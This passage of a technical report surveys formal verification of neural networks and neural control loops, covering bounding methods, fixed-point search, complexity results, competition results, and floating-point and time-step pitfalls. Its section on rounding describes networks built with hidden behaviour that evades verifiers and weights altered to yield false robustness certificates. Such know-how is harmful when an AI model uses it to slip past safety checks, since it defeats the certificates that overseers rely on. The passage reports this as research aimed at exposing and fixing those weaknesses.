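Semidefinite relaxation bounds the network's outputs over all permitted inputs without following any iteration. It starts from the same exact description of ReLU by quadratic constraints that sum-of-squares proofs use, with Wz + Ux + b as the input and z as the output. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) relaxes these constraints to a semidefinite program. Its most precise version took about 1,350 seconds per image.

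### What these methods have certified

Most of the published results concern image classifiers and come from 2021 and 2022, so they are no longer current. The table gives Müller and colleagues' counts for the first 100 test images. The radius is the largest change allowed in each pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The number of images for which a search found no counterexample is an upper limit on how many any sound verifier could certify.

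| Network | Radius | Withstood attacks | Semidefinite | Craft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40 units | 0.05 | 70 | 18 | 36 |
| MNIST, 87 units | 0.01 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| MNIST, 87 units | 0.05 | 75 | 24 | 30 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 648 units | 0.05 | 80 | – | 68 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 800 units | 2/255 | 32 | – | 29 |

On a network with 87 units at radius 0.05, the semidefinite method took 600 seconds per image and Craft took 16. The semidefinite solver could not handle more than 87 units. When Craft used boxes instead of zonotopes, it certified none of the 100 images.

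Boxes can work well if the network has been trained for them. Jafarpour and colleagues (2022) penalized the embedding's worst-case output during training. At radius 0.1, the resulting MNIST network's predictions were certified on 83.1% of test images and withstood attacks on 85.8%, so the bounds were nearly tight. Without this training, the same kind of network had 0% and 8.0%. In *CerDEQ*, Li, Wang and Lin (2022) certified about 35% of the harder CIFAR-10 images at radius 8/255 (a certified error of 64.7%). They describe this as better than layered networks with ordinary convolutional and linear layers had achieved.

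The test closest to control is Craft's analysis of a collision-avoidance policy for aircraft. A network of 100 units receives the position and heading of an intruder and recommends one of five actions, such as a strong left turn. Müller and colleagues split the input region into boxes and certified the recommendation on 82.8% of the region. Boxes on the boundary between two recommendations cannot be certified. They also found a small pocket that Craft could not certify, surrounded by an area where it had certified a strong right turn. The result covers the network's recommendation for each position separately, not the flight path that follows from those recommendations.

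Later work has moved away from exact enclosures. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) uses random smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Its guarantees hold with high probability rather than certainty, and they apply to the vote, not to the original network. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies networks whose weights have been rounded to save memory. Such a network still has exactly one solution if the rounding changes W by a matrix of norm less than the monotone margin m. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* certifies the stability of control loops whose controller is an implicit network.

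### Fixed points of recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same kind of update, but its user cares about the whole sequence of states. With a constant input, its fixed points help explain what it computes. A stable fixed point can store a memory, and an unstable one can mark the boundary between two decisions. For example, the neuron that updates z to tanh(2z) has stable fixed points at about ±0.958, so it can store one bit. A network that meets any of the three conditions above has only one fixed point for each input and cannot store a bit in this way. To understand networks with memory, researchers therefore have to search for the fixed points.

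Sussillo and Barak (2013) popularized searching numerically for the fixed points of an update F by minimizing the squared speed |F(z) − z|² from many starting states, usually taken from the network's own trajectories. Unlike forward simulation, this finds unstable fixed points as well as stable ones. But the minimization can stop at a slow point, where the speed is low but not zero, and it finds only the fixed points that its starting states lead to. In the one-neuron loop dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x), minimizing the squared speed from any start between −0.88 and 0.88 leads to 0. If all the starting states come from trajectories that have nearly settled, the search misses the two outer equilibria. Newton-type tests can certify the points found, but they can't show that the list is complete.

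Piecewise-linear recurrent networks allow an exact calculation. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study networks with M units and the update

z ← Az + W ReLU(z) + h,

where A is diagonal. As with ReLU controllers, each of the 2^M activation patterns gives a linear system, whose solution is a real fixed point only if its signs match the pattern. Their algorithm, SCYFI, picks a pattern at random and solves its system. If the signs don't match, it takes the pattern of the solution it has just found and solves again. After a set number of failures, it restarts from a new random pattern. The same procedure finds cycles of k states by choosing k patterns at once.

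A single unit with the update 0.5z + ReLU(z) + h has two fixed points when h = −0.25, one at −0.5 with the ReLU "off" and one at 0.5 with it "on". When h = 0.25, the "on" pattern gives −0.5 and the "off" pattern gives 0.5, so each solution belongs to the other pattern and neither is a real fixed point. SCYFI switches between the two patterns until it reaches its limit. This proves that the single unit has no fixed point, because both possible patterns have failed, but with 30 units a failed search might only mean that SCYFI kept revisiting wrong patterns without trying a right one.

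Each point that SCYFI finds is exact up to rounding in the linear solver, so it does not return slow points. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that the search succeeds with probability 1 if the number of restarts is large enough, but that number could be very large. If SCYFI could reach some fixed point of a 30-unit network only by starting from that point's own pattern, a million restarts would miss it 99.9% of the time.

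In practice, the search is much faster than this. Eisenmann and colleagues built networks with one known fixed point and counted the patterns SCYFI tried before finding it. For realistic eigenvalues, the count grew at most polynomially with M, whereas the total number of patterns doubles with each added unit. However, this test does not measure how many other fixed points SCYFI misses. Eisenmann and colleagues note that a complete list to compare against generally cannot be obtained in higher dimensions.

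For some networks of practical interest, a computer can find every fixed point. Eisenmann and colleagues trained one on voltage recordings from a rodent's brain cell, with six state variables and 20 hidden ReLUs. The ReLUs have 2^20 on/off patterns, about a million, but the 20 flat surfaces where they switch divide the six-dimensional space into at most 60,460 regions. A computer can solve a small linear system for each region in seconds and so prove that no fixed point is missing. However, the network reproduces the cell's spikes with a stable cycle of 39 states, and finding all cycles of that length the same way would require checking every sequence of 39 regions, which is impossible.

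Eisenmann and colleagues used SCYFI to explain sudden jumps in the training error. A single unit that updates its state z to az + h has its fixed point at h/(1 − a). As training moves a towards 1, both the fixed point and its derivative with respect to a go to infinity. They prove that the same happens in larger networks when a stable fixed point or cycle goes to infinity as an eigenvalue reaches 1. In the brain-cell network, this made the states diverge, and the network lost what it had learned.

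*Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* has since applied SCYFI to continuous-time networks. The low-rank networks in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* allow a complete search even when they are larger, because a network with 100 units and three-dimensional activity has at most 166,751 regions.

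## How cost grows with dimension, width and depth

People use "dimension" for three quantities that affect the computation a proof needs in different ways. The number of state variables, n, is the number of directions in which a region extends. The width, N, is the number of neurons in a layer. The depth, D, is the number of functions applied one after another, including the network's layers and, if a verifier follows trajectories, the time steps. The deep cart-pole loop of Cyranka and colleagues has four state variables, but its hidden layers have 400 and 300 neurons, and each simulated second takes 100 steps.

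### One equilibrium at a time

A Newton-type test on n unknowns inverts an n × n matrix, which takes about n³ multiplications. It also bounds n² first derivatives and, for the radii polynomial, n³ second derivatives. Enclosing the Jacobian of a network with N neurons per layer takes about nN² multiplications per layer. With 12 state variables and 400 neurons per layer, the inversion takes about 1,700 multiplications and each layer about 2 million. Even with the 1,202 unknowns in Kuehn and Queirolo's proof for a 400-unit network, the inversion takes fewer than two billion multiplications, or about a second on an ordinary computer.

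These running times are polynomial in n and N, but they cover only one attempt at one equilibrium. Twelve independent copies of the one-neuron loop x' = x − 2 tanh(x) have 3¹² = 531,441 equilibria, because each copy has three. No method can list all the equilibria of n such copies in time polynomial in n, because their number grows exponentially.

### Covering a region

Dividing the range of each of 12 state variables into 100 intervals gives 100¹² = 10²⁴ boxes. A computer that checked a billion boxes per second would need about 32 million years to check them all.

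Adaptive splitting avoids most of these boxes by using small ones only where they are needed. Suppose the equilibrium is at the centre of the cube [−1, 1]¹², and a verifier can exclude any box whose width is at most its distance from the equilibrium, measured by the largest coordinate in absolute value. The shell between distances d and 2d then needs 4¹² − 2¹² boxes, or about 17 million. Six such shells cover everything from distance 1/64 to 1 with about 100 million boxes, and each further halving of the inner distance adds one more shell.

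The number of boxes is still exponential in n and very sensitive to how tight the bounds are. If the verifier can exclude a box only when its width is at most a fifth of its distance, the number of boxes grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in 12 dimensions, compared with 25 in two dimensions.

Parallel hardware helps less than its speed suggests. Li and colleagues write that alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. In 12 dimensions, halving every side of every box multiplies the number of boxes by 4,096, so a ten-thousandfold speedup allows little more than one halving in the same time.

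For the search for central configurations of gravitating bodies, Moczurad and Zgliczyński calculate that if boxes have to be 0.01 wide, each body added in a square of side 2 multiplies the number of boxes by 40,000. The actual run time grew by a factor of only about 150 from five bodies to six, and about 100 from six to seven, but this growth still made a complete list for eight bodies infeasible.

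Training can also reduce the number of boxes. The certified training run for the 2D quadrotor, which has six state variables, ended with 29 million boxes, about as many as a uniform grid with 17 or 18 slices along each dimension.

For some tests, the work within each box grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With n state variables, the exact contraction test checks 2ⁿ corners of a box of matrices, which is more than a billion for n = 30, and splitting the region multiplies this by the number of boxes. Related questions are also unlikely to have a fast exact test, since Poljak and Rohn proved in 1993 that deciding whether an interval matrix contains a matrix with no inverse is NP-hard. Newton-type tests avoid this difficulty by checking a simpler condition that guarantees invertibility, but they sometimes fail even when every matrix is invertible.

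### Why width loosens intervals

Suppose a layer has 400 inputs and 400 outputs, and its weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/400, a common scale at the start of training. The average absolute value of a weight is 0.05 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.04. Interval arithmetic adds 400 of these absolute values for each output, so an input box of radius r gives output intervals of radius about 16r. But the matrix increases the Euclidean distance between two points by a factor of at most about 2. For a layer with N inputs, N outputs and weight variance 1/N, the interval factor grows as about 0.8√N, while the maximum distance factor stays near 2.

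For one layer, 16r is the correct range of each output. The error comes from treating the outputs as independent. Every point of the input box is within 20r of its centre, so every output vector is within about 40r of the image of the centre, but the corners of the output box are 320r away from that image.

Later layers then act on points that the network never produces. If the activation functions have slope 1, three such layers combine into a single matrix whose rows still have length about 1, so the true radius of each output is again about 16r. Intervals give 16³r, or about 4,000r, which is too large by a factor of about 250. With ReLUs, the growth is closer to 8-fold per layer, because a ReLU turns [−ρ, ρ] into [0, ρ], which halves the radius. A tanh neuron never outputs more than 1 in magnitude, so the intervals stop growing once the neurons saturate, but by then they cover almost the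 whole range of possible outputs.

Splitting 12 state variables finely enough to make up for a single 16-fold loss would multiply the number of boxes by 16¹², or about 3 × 10¹⁴. A local proof only has to start with a box 16 times smaller. This is largely why a 400-unit network posed little difficulty for a Newton-type test, while Cyranka and colleagues could not enclose long trajectories of a network of similar width.

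Linear bound propagation multiplies the signed matrices before it takes any absolute values, so positive and negative weights can cancel. For ReLU networks, it is exact if no neuron is unstable. Computing these bounds for every hidden neuron in a network with D layers of N neurons takes about D²N³/2 multiplications, because the bounds for each layer have to pass back through all the earlier ones. For three layers of 400 neurons, that is a few hundred million multiplications, which a computer can do quickly. Wide networks take much more computation to verify when many neurons are unstable and the verifier has to split them.

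### Depth and repeated steps

Overestimation also compounds over time steps. If each step makes an enclosure 1% larger than it should be, the enclosure is 1.6 times the size it should be after 50 steps and 145 times after 500.

Depth can also make the function itself more complicated. On [0, 1], the tent map

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it D times takes D layers of two neurons and gives a zigzag with 2^D linear pieces, each running between 0 and 1. The loop x' = −x + T(T(…T(x)…)) has one equilibrium on each piece. With 20 layers, 40 neurons produce 1,048,576 equilibria. With the same linear plant, 40 ReLUs in a single hidden layer create at most 41 pieces and therefore at most 41 isolated equilibria. The slopes of the 20-layer zigzag are about a million in size, so a trained controller is unlikely to resemble it, but a bound that holds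 for every network has to allow for it.

### What makes the problem hard in the worst case

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input to a given network satisfies a given set of linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs. A problem is NP-complete if its proposed solutions are easy to check and every other problem whose solutions are easy to check can be translated into it. Here, an activation pattern can serve as the proposed solution. Fixing the pattern turns the network into a linear function, so linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists.

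The hardness comes from logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) satisfies them all. A ReLU network can encode this question with two kinds of terms:

- For the clause above, ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
- For each variable, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, which rules out fractional values.

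Let p(x) be the sum of these terms. Every term is non-negative for x in [0, 1], so p(x) is zero exactly when x is a satisfying choice. The loop x₁' = p(x), with all other derivatives zero, therefore has an equilibrium in the unit box exactly when the formula can be satisfied. So it is also NP-complete to decide whether a loop with a linear plant and a ReLU controller has an equilibrium in a given box, even if the controller has only one hidden layer.

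The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, includes a test set of this kind, SAT ReLU. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. Three of the seven tools solved all 100, one solved 59 and one solved 44. NP-completeness concerns the worst case as the number of variables grows, so an instance of moderate size need not be hard. NP-completeness also requires the number of inputs to grow. For a fixed number of state variables and one hidden layer, the number of linear regions grows only polynomially with N, so a program can check them all in polynomial time.

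Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous map g from an n-dimensional box into itself has a fixed point, but finding even an approximate one can take many evaluations of g. Suppose that g(x) − x has Lipschitz constant L and the goal is a point where |g(x) − x| ≤ ε. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis showed in 1989 that for algorithms that learn about g only by evaluating it, the worst-case number of evaluations grows at least like (L/ε)^(n−2) for a fixed n of 3 or more. Chen and Deng raised the exponent to n − 1 in 2005. If L/ε is 100, each additional state variable multiplies the worst-case number of evaluations by about 100.

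This bound does not apply to contractions. If g shrinks distances by a factor of 0.9 at each step, 132 steps reduce the error by a factor of a million in any number of dimensions. The bound also does not apply to algorithms that read the network's weights. For those algorithms, work by Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) implies that finding an exact fixed point of a ReLU network that maps a box into itself is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems.

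### What interval and convex bounds can express

These results concern how long an exact answer takes. Others concern whether any network can make a particular kind of bound tight, and two of these seem at first to contradict each other.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded box in a form that suits plain interval arithmetic. For every tolerance δ > 0, there is such a network for which interval arithmetic on any smaller box inside the original gives the function's true range to within δ. In 2021, they proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a consistent set of robustness requirements on those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove for that network.

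The two theorems are compatible because the tolerance and the network are chosen in a different order. The positive result concerns a network built to meet a given tolerance. In the negative result, the network is already fixed when the requirement is set, so the requirement can be stricter than the tolerance the network achieves.

The positive result has limited use for controllers. The construction places small bumps on a grid over the input box, so the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of inputs. There is also no evidence that ordinary training would find such a network. Even tight bounds on the controller do not give tight bounds on the closed loop, because of the dependency problem.

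Linear relaxations also have limits. The maximum of two numbers can be written as max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, replacing the ReLU with its upper linear bound gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues showed in 2024 that no ReLU network computes this function in a way that makes the relaxation exact on every box, even with the tightest convex relaxation of each separate neuron. In 2019, Salman, Yang and colleagues had called the limit shared by all such methods a "convex relaxation barrier".

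The barrier applies only to verifiers that relax each neuron separately and never split. A single split of the square along x₁ = x₂ makes the bound exact. Alpha-beta-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that involve several neurons together. These methods all take more computation, and the worst-case results rule out a polynomial-time method that always closes the gap, unless P = NP.

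### VNN-COMP: networks on their own

VNN-COMP tests networks by themselves, although some of its networks have a plant model built in. In 2025, seven tools ran on 25 benchmarks, on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. (A seventh edition was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon, according to Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026).) Alpha-beta-CROWN came first, with these results on a selection of the benchmarks:

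| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Lyapunov stability of a 2D quadrotor | 6 | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
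| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but the transformers were the hardest networks in the table. Some VGG16 questions let only one pixel change, whereas every transformer question lets all of them change, and transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The shares also depend on who chose the questions and how. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks and removed the questions that basic CROWN could already prove, so 129 of 200 understates the share of all such questions that the tool can answer.

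The two control benchmarks are the most relevant to this report. The safety certificates have to hold for every state in a bounded region, not just near sample points. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 12, and NeuralSAT, the runner-up overall, solved 10. No other tool has a scored result on the Lyapunov benchmark. In that benchmark, a ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations, and tools must check whether V decreases on rings between two of its levels. The alpha-beta-CROWN team reports that a new technique for discarding parts of boxes cut the running time on Lyapunov problems by more than half.

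Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, shows that the same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how its network is written. It rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 78% of the questions, PyRAT 35% and nnenum 11%. But all three had solved at least 99% of the original questions from ACAS Xu, one of the benchmark's four sources.

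Some tools also reported false statements as proved. One benchmark has 50 statements, each with a hidden counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the statements as proved and CORA reported 18. The strict scoring rule did not penalize these answers. When the organizers allowed counterexamples a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the number of wrong answers rose by 12 for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA.

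NNV reported 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 questions, far more than any other tool. Alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs are wrong, and the tolerant rule penalized 19. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. A verifier's share of solved questions can therefore be misleading without its count of wrong answers.

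### ARCH-COMP: networks in a loop

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a sister competition for closed loops, in which four tools were applied to 12 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks involve checking whether all trajectories from a box of starting states avoid a danger or reach a goal within a fixed time. The networks are much smaller than those in VNN-COMP, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

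The table gives run times in seconds for three of the tools on the harder benchmarks. A dash means the tool reports no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, robustly trained | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 | 135 | not verified |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
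| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 227 (smaller starting set) | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | unknown |

Training can change how difficult a controller is to verify, even when the number of state variables stays the same. The two navigation controllers control the same plant and have the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They differ only in how they were trained. CROWN-Reach split the starting box into 25 pieces for the robustly trained controller and 640 for the ordinary one.

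The quadrotor result is also weaker than a full 12-dimensional proof, because six of the 12 variables start at exactly zero, leaving a six-dimensional starting set. CROWN-Reach still had to split this set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. CORA took 33 seconds using polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides and so lose less information at each step. JuliaReach could verify only a starting box 100 times narrower in each of the six directions. Covering the full set with boxes of that size would take 10¹² runs of about ten seconds each, or roughly 300,000 years.

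The cart-pole has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail because of this high frequency. CORA succeeded with the starting box shrunk to 40% of its original width in each dimension, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume.

No tool verified the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear limit. The margin is also very thin, with a speed of 0.396 against a limit of 0.403 at one corner of the starting set. JuliaReach verified the property after halving the range of starting velocities, which lowers the speed at that corner to 0.198.

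Disproving a claim can be much faster than proving it, since one trajectory that violates it is enough. The airplane benchmark also has 12 state variables, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all refuted its safety claim in under seven seconds.

The fourth tool, immrax, reports results for six questions, but it assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at intervals. This changes the control loop and therefore some of the answers. For example, the single pendulum, which the other three tools verified, fails its specification under continuous control.

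The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, though JuliaReach became faster. On one benchmark with four state variables, its time fell from 232 seconds to 66. If running time were proportional to the number of boxes, that speedup would allow boxes about a quarter narrower in each direction in the original time.

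## Arithmetic, time steps and plant models

A certificate for a closed loop is a theorem about equations. The machine that eventually runs differs from those equations in several ways:

- The equations use exact real numbers, but computers round almost every result, both in the verifier and in the controller.
- The equations let the controller act continuously, or they advance the state by a fixed formula and time step. A real controller reads its sensors at intervals, and the plant keeps moving in between.
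- The equations contain masses, friction coefficients and other constants that nobody knows exactly. They may also leave out wind, sensor error and delays.

The theorem applies to the machine only if its statement allows for these differences.

### Rounding in the verifier

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits, 24 in single precision and 53 in double. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1, but single precision gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 digits and rounds back to 2²⁴.

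A verifier that computes bounds this way would return the interval [0, 0], which excludes the true value, 1. Outward rounding prevents this error by rounding the lower end of the first sum down to 2²⁴ and the upper end up to 2²⁴ + 2. The final interval is then [0, 2], which is wide but contains 1. Outward rounding is why the interval proofs of Cyranka and colleagues are valid despite floating-point error.

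Fast verifiers that run on graphics processors often omit outward rounding because standard matrix-multiplication libraries round to the nearest representable number. Sources disagree about whether alpha-beta-CROWN accounts for its own rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists it with Marabou, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic even in their own computation. Szász and colleagues write that CROWN-family methods handle their own rounding and bound the exact network correctly.

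Rounding error matters for stability proofs because their margins can be tiny. In one example, Li and colleagues check that a Lyapunov function V decreases, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. When V is between 8 and 16, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so one rounding error can use up the whole tolerance. Double precision makes this much less likely, but ruling it out requires a bound on the error.

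Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims about an ordinary trained network. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

Accounting for rounding can prevent a GPU verifier from certifying most of the inputs it could otherwise certify. Murray tested GPUPoly, which has a mode for single-precision networks, on five image classifiers. When rounding was ignored, its method could certify between 41% and 97% of the test images, depending on the classifier, counting only correctly classified images. In single-precision mode, the figure was 90% for the easiest classifier and at most 0.02% for each of the others.

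### Rounding in the deployed network

A verifier that computes without error may still prove a theorem about a different network from the one deployed, because the deployed network also rounds, and its output depends on the order in which it adds numbers. In the example above, single precision gives 1 if the subtraction comes before the addition of 1. The order can change with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel hardware it can change between runs.

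Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular precision or order of addition would trigger. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. All eight verifiers they tested missed the behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest of three cases that depended on order. The paper offers no verifier that avoids the problem, but it proves that interval bounds are valid for the deployed network if they follow its exact order of operations, precision and rounding.

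These networks were built to deceive, but Murray also tested ordinary ones, using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. The certifier bounds how fast the output can change and checks that no input within a given distance can change the network's decision. For three image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. After Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding error, the certifier issued false certificates at the normal distances for 24, 204 and 370 test images. The altered networks were almost as accurate as the originals.

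Murray's remedy computes a separate bound on the difference between the floating-point network and the exact one, and requires that much extra margin. This reduced the share of certified images from 95.74% to 95.50% on an MNIST network and from 46% to 19% on a CIFAR-10 network. Using measurements from a double-precision run raised the CIFAR-10 share back to 33%. The theory does not cover tanh, whose floating-point implementation introduces rounding errors of its own.

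Another approach is to verify the controller's program code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general-purpose program verifiers on such code and notes that they do not scale well to large networks. These verifiers may be better suited to small controllers.

VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of these problems. Under the old tolerance, one tool could prove a statement while another disproved it, and both counted as correct. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a counterexample's input must now satisfy the original limits exactly. If its output satisfies them only within 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns full points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof. The organizers compute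 the output with one fixed software version and acknowledge that it may not match the exact network's output either.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Verifiers are large programs with bugs, and proving one correct is nearly infeasible. It is more practical to have the verifier output a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

For ReLU networks, the certificate can consist of multipliers for linear equations and inequalities. For example, the saturated loop x' = x − 2 sat(x) has no equilibrium on [0.5, 1.5]. With y = ReLU(x − 1), an equilibrium requires 2y = x, and the line bounding the ReLU from above on this interval gives y ≤ 0.5x − 0.25. Doubling the inequality and substituting the equation gives x ≤ x − 0.5, which is impossible. The multipliers are 1 for the equation and 2 for the inequality. By the Farkas lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear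 equations and inequalities has no solution.

If the verifier splits neurons, the certificate is a tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes it as a copy of the verifier's search, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the branches cover every case and that each list produces a contradiction. The verifier can find the multipliers by any method, and can round along the way, as long as the checker computes exactly. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) therefore exports the multipliers as fractions.

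The checker also needs scrutiny. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a version rewritten with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The paper proves that the new checker uses the Farkas lemma correctly, but leaves proving the whole program correct to later work. On 90 proofs about a robot-navigation network, the new checker took about 106 seconds per proof, compared with 0.05 seconds for the old one.

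Proof assistants can go further and define the network itself inside the logic. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) does this in Lean, with a bit-level definition of single-precision arithmetic. One of its examples trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function. A small search for counterexamples took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with the Lean arithmetic. The proofs do not cover code that runs on graphics processors. *FloatLib* (2026) is another verified floating-point library for Lean.

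Most of this work concerns a network on its own. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that newer solvers, including those for dynamic guarantees, do not yet produce certificates. A certificate for a closed loop would also have to cover the plant's nonlinear terms.

### Time steps

A discrete-time certificate covers one integration scheme and one step size. In an example by Li and colleagues, the step size of 0.1 is a constant inside the function passed to the verifier. Changing it changes the function, which then needs a new proof. Alternatively, the step size can be an extra input that ranges over an interval, so that a single proof covers every step size in that interval.

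The integration scheme can matter even when the time step stays the same. In pendulum tests by Cyranka and colleagues, switching from semi-implicit to explicit Euler lowered the published formula's mean return from about −150 to −703 but hardly affected the deep network.

Both schemes have exactly the same equilibria as the differential equation, but these may not have the same stability. Under explicit Euler, an eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian becomes 1 + hλ, and the equilibrium is stable if every such number has absolute value below 1. Consider a weakly damped loop,

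x'' = −4x − 0.1x'.

The loop's oscillations die out in continuous time, but under explicit Euler they die out only if the time step h is below 0.025. At h = 0.05, they grow by about 65% in 200 steps under explicit Euler and shrink by about 39% under semi-implicit Euler. A stability certificate at this time step would therefore be correct for the semi-implicit loop but false for the explicit one.

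A scheme can also add periodic orbits, as Euler's method does in the one-neuron loop at h = 3. The pendulum orbits probably come from the differential equation itself, although no theorem covers the equation directly. The published formula has proven orbits under both schemes at steps as short as 0.001, and orbits created by Euler's error should disappear as the step shrinks. In the training simulator, all 100 runs that Cyranka and colleagues plotted for this formula settled upright, probably because the simulator is too coarse to show such an orbit.

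Neither Euler's method nor the continuous loop describes a digital controller exactly. Suppose the one-neuron controller measures x, then holds its output u constant for a time h. Solving x' = x + u over that period gives the next state,

x + (eʰ − 1)(x + u).

This is Euler's formula with eʰ − 1 in place of h. At h = 0.05 the difference is negligible (0.0513 against 0.05). But in the Euler model 0 is stable for every h below 2, while in the sampled loop it is stable only for h below ln 3, about 1.10. If the controller acts every 1.5 units of time, a stability certificate can therefore be correct for the Euler model even though the sampled loop is unstable. For nonlinear plants, where no such formula is available, reachability tools such as CORA enclose the plant's motion between controller updates.

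### Uncertain parameters

An uncertain constant can enter a proof as an interval. Suppose the plant's growth rate a is known only to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so the one-neuron loop is

x' = ax − 2 tanh(x).

The interval Newton test still works. On X = [1.6, 2.3] with centre c = 1.9, f(c) lies in [−0.203, 0.178] and the slope lies in [0.598, 1.022]. The result is [1.60, 2.24] to two decimals, which lies inside X, so X contains exactly one equilibrium for each value of a in the range. That equilibrium depends on a, moving from 2.164 at a = 0.9 to 1.701 at a = 1.1. Splitting the range of a gives tighter enclosures, but each uncertain parameter adds a dimension to the region that the verifier may have to split.

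The test cannot succeed on a box around 0 if the range of a includes 2, where the three equilibria merge into one.

An uncertain parameter can move the intended equilibrium too. Suppose a controller outputs the thrust that holds a 1 kg drone at its target height, plus 4 newtons for every metre the drone is below it. With an extra 20 grams on board, the drone comes to rest about 5 cm below the target. Subtracting the network's output at the target does not help, because the thrust that holds the drone there now depends on an unknown mass. A proof that covers every mass in the range can therefore show convergence only to some point near the target.

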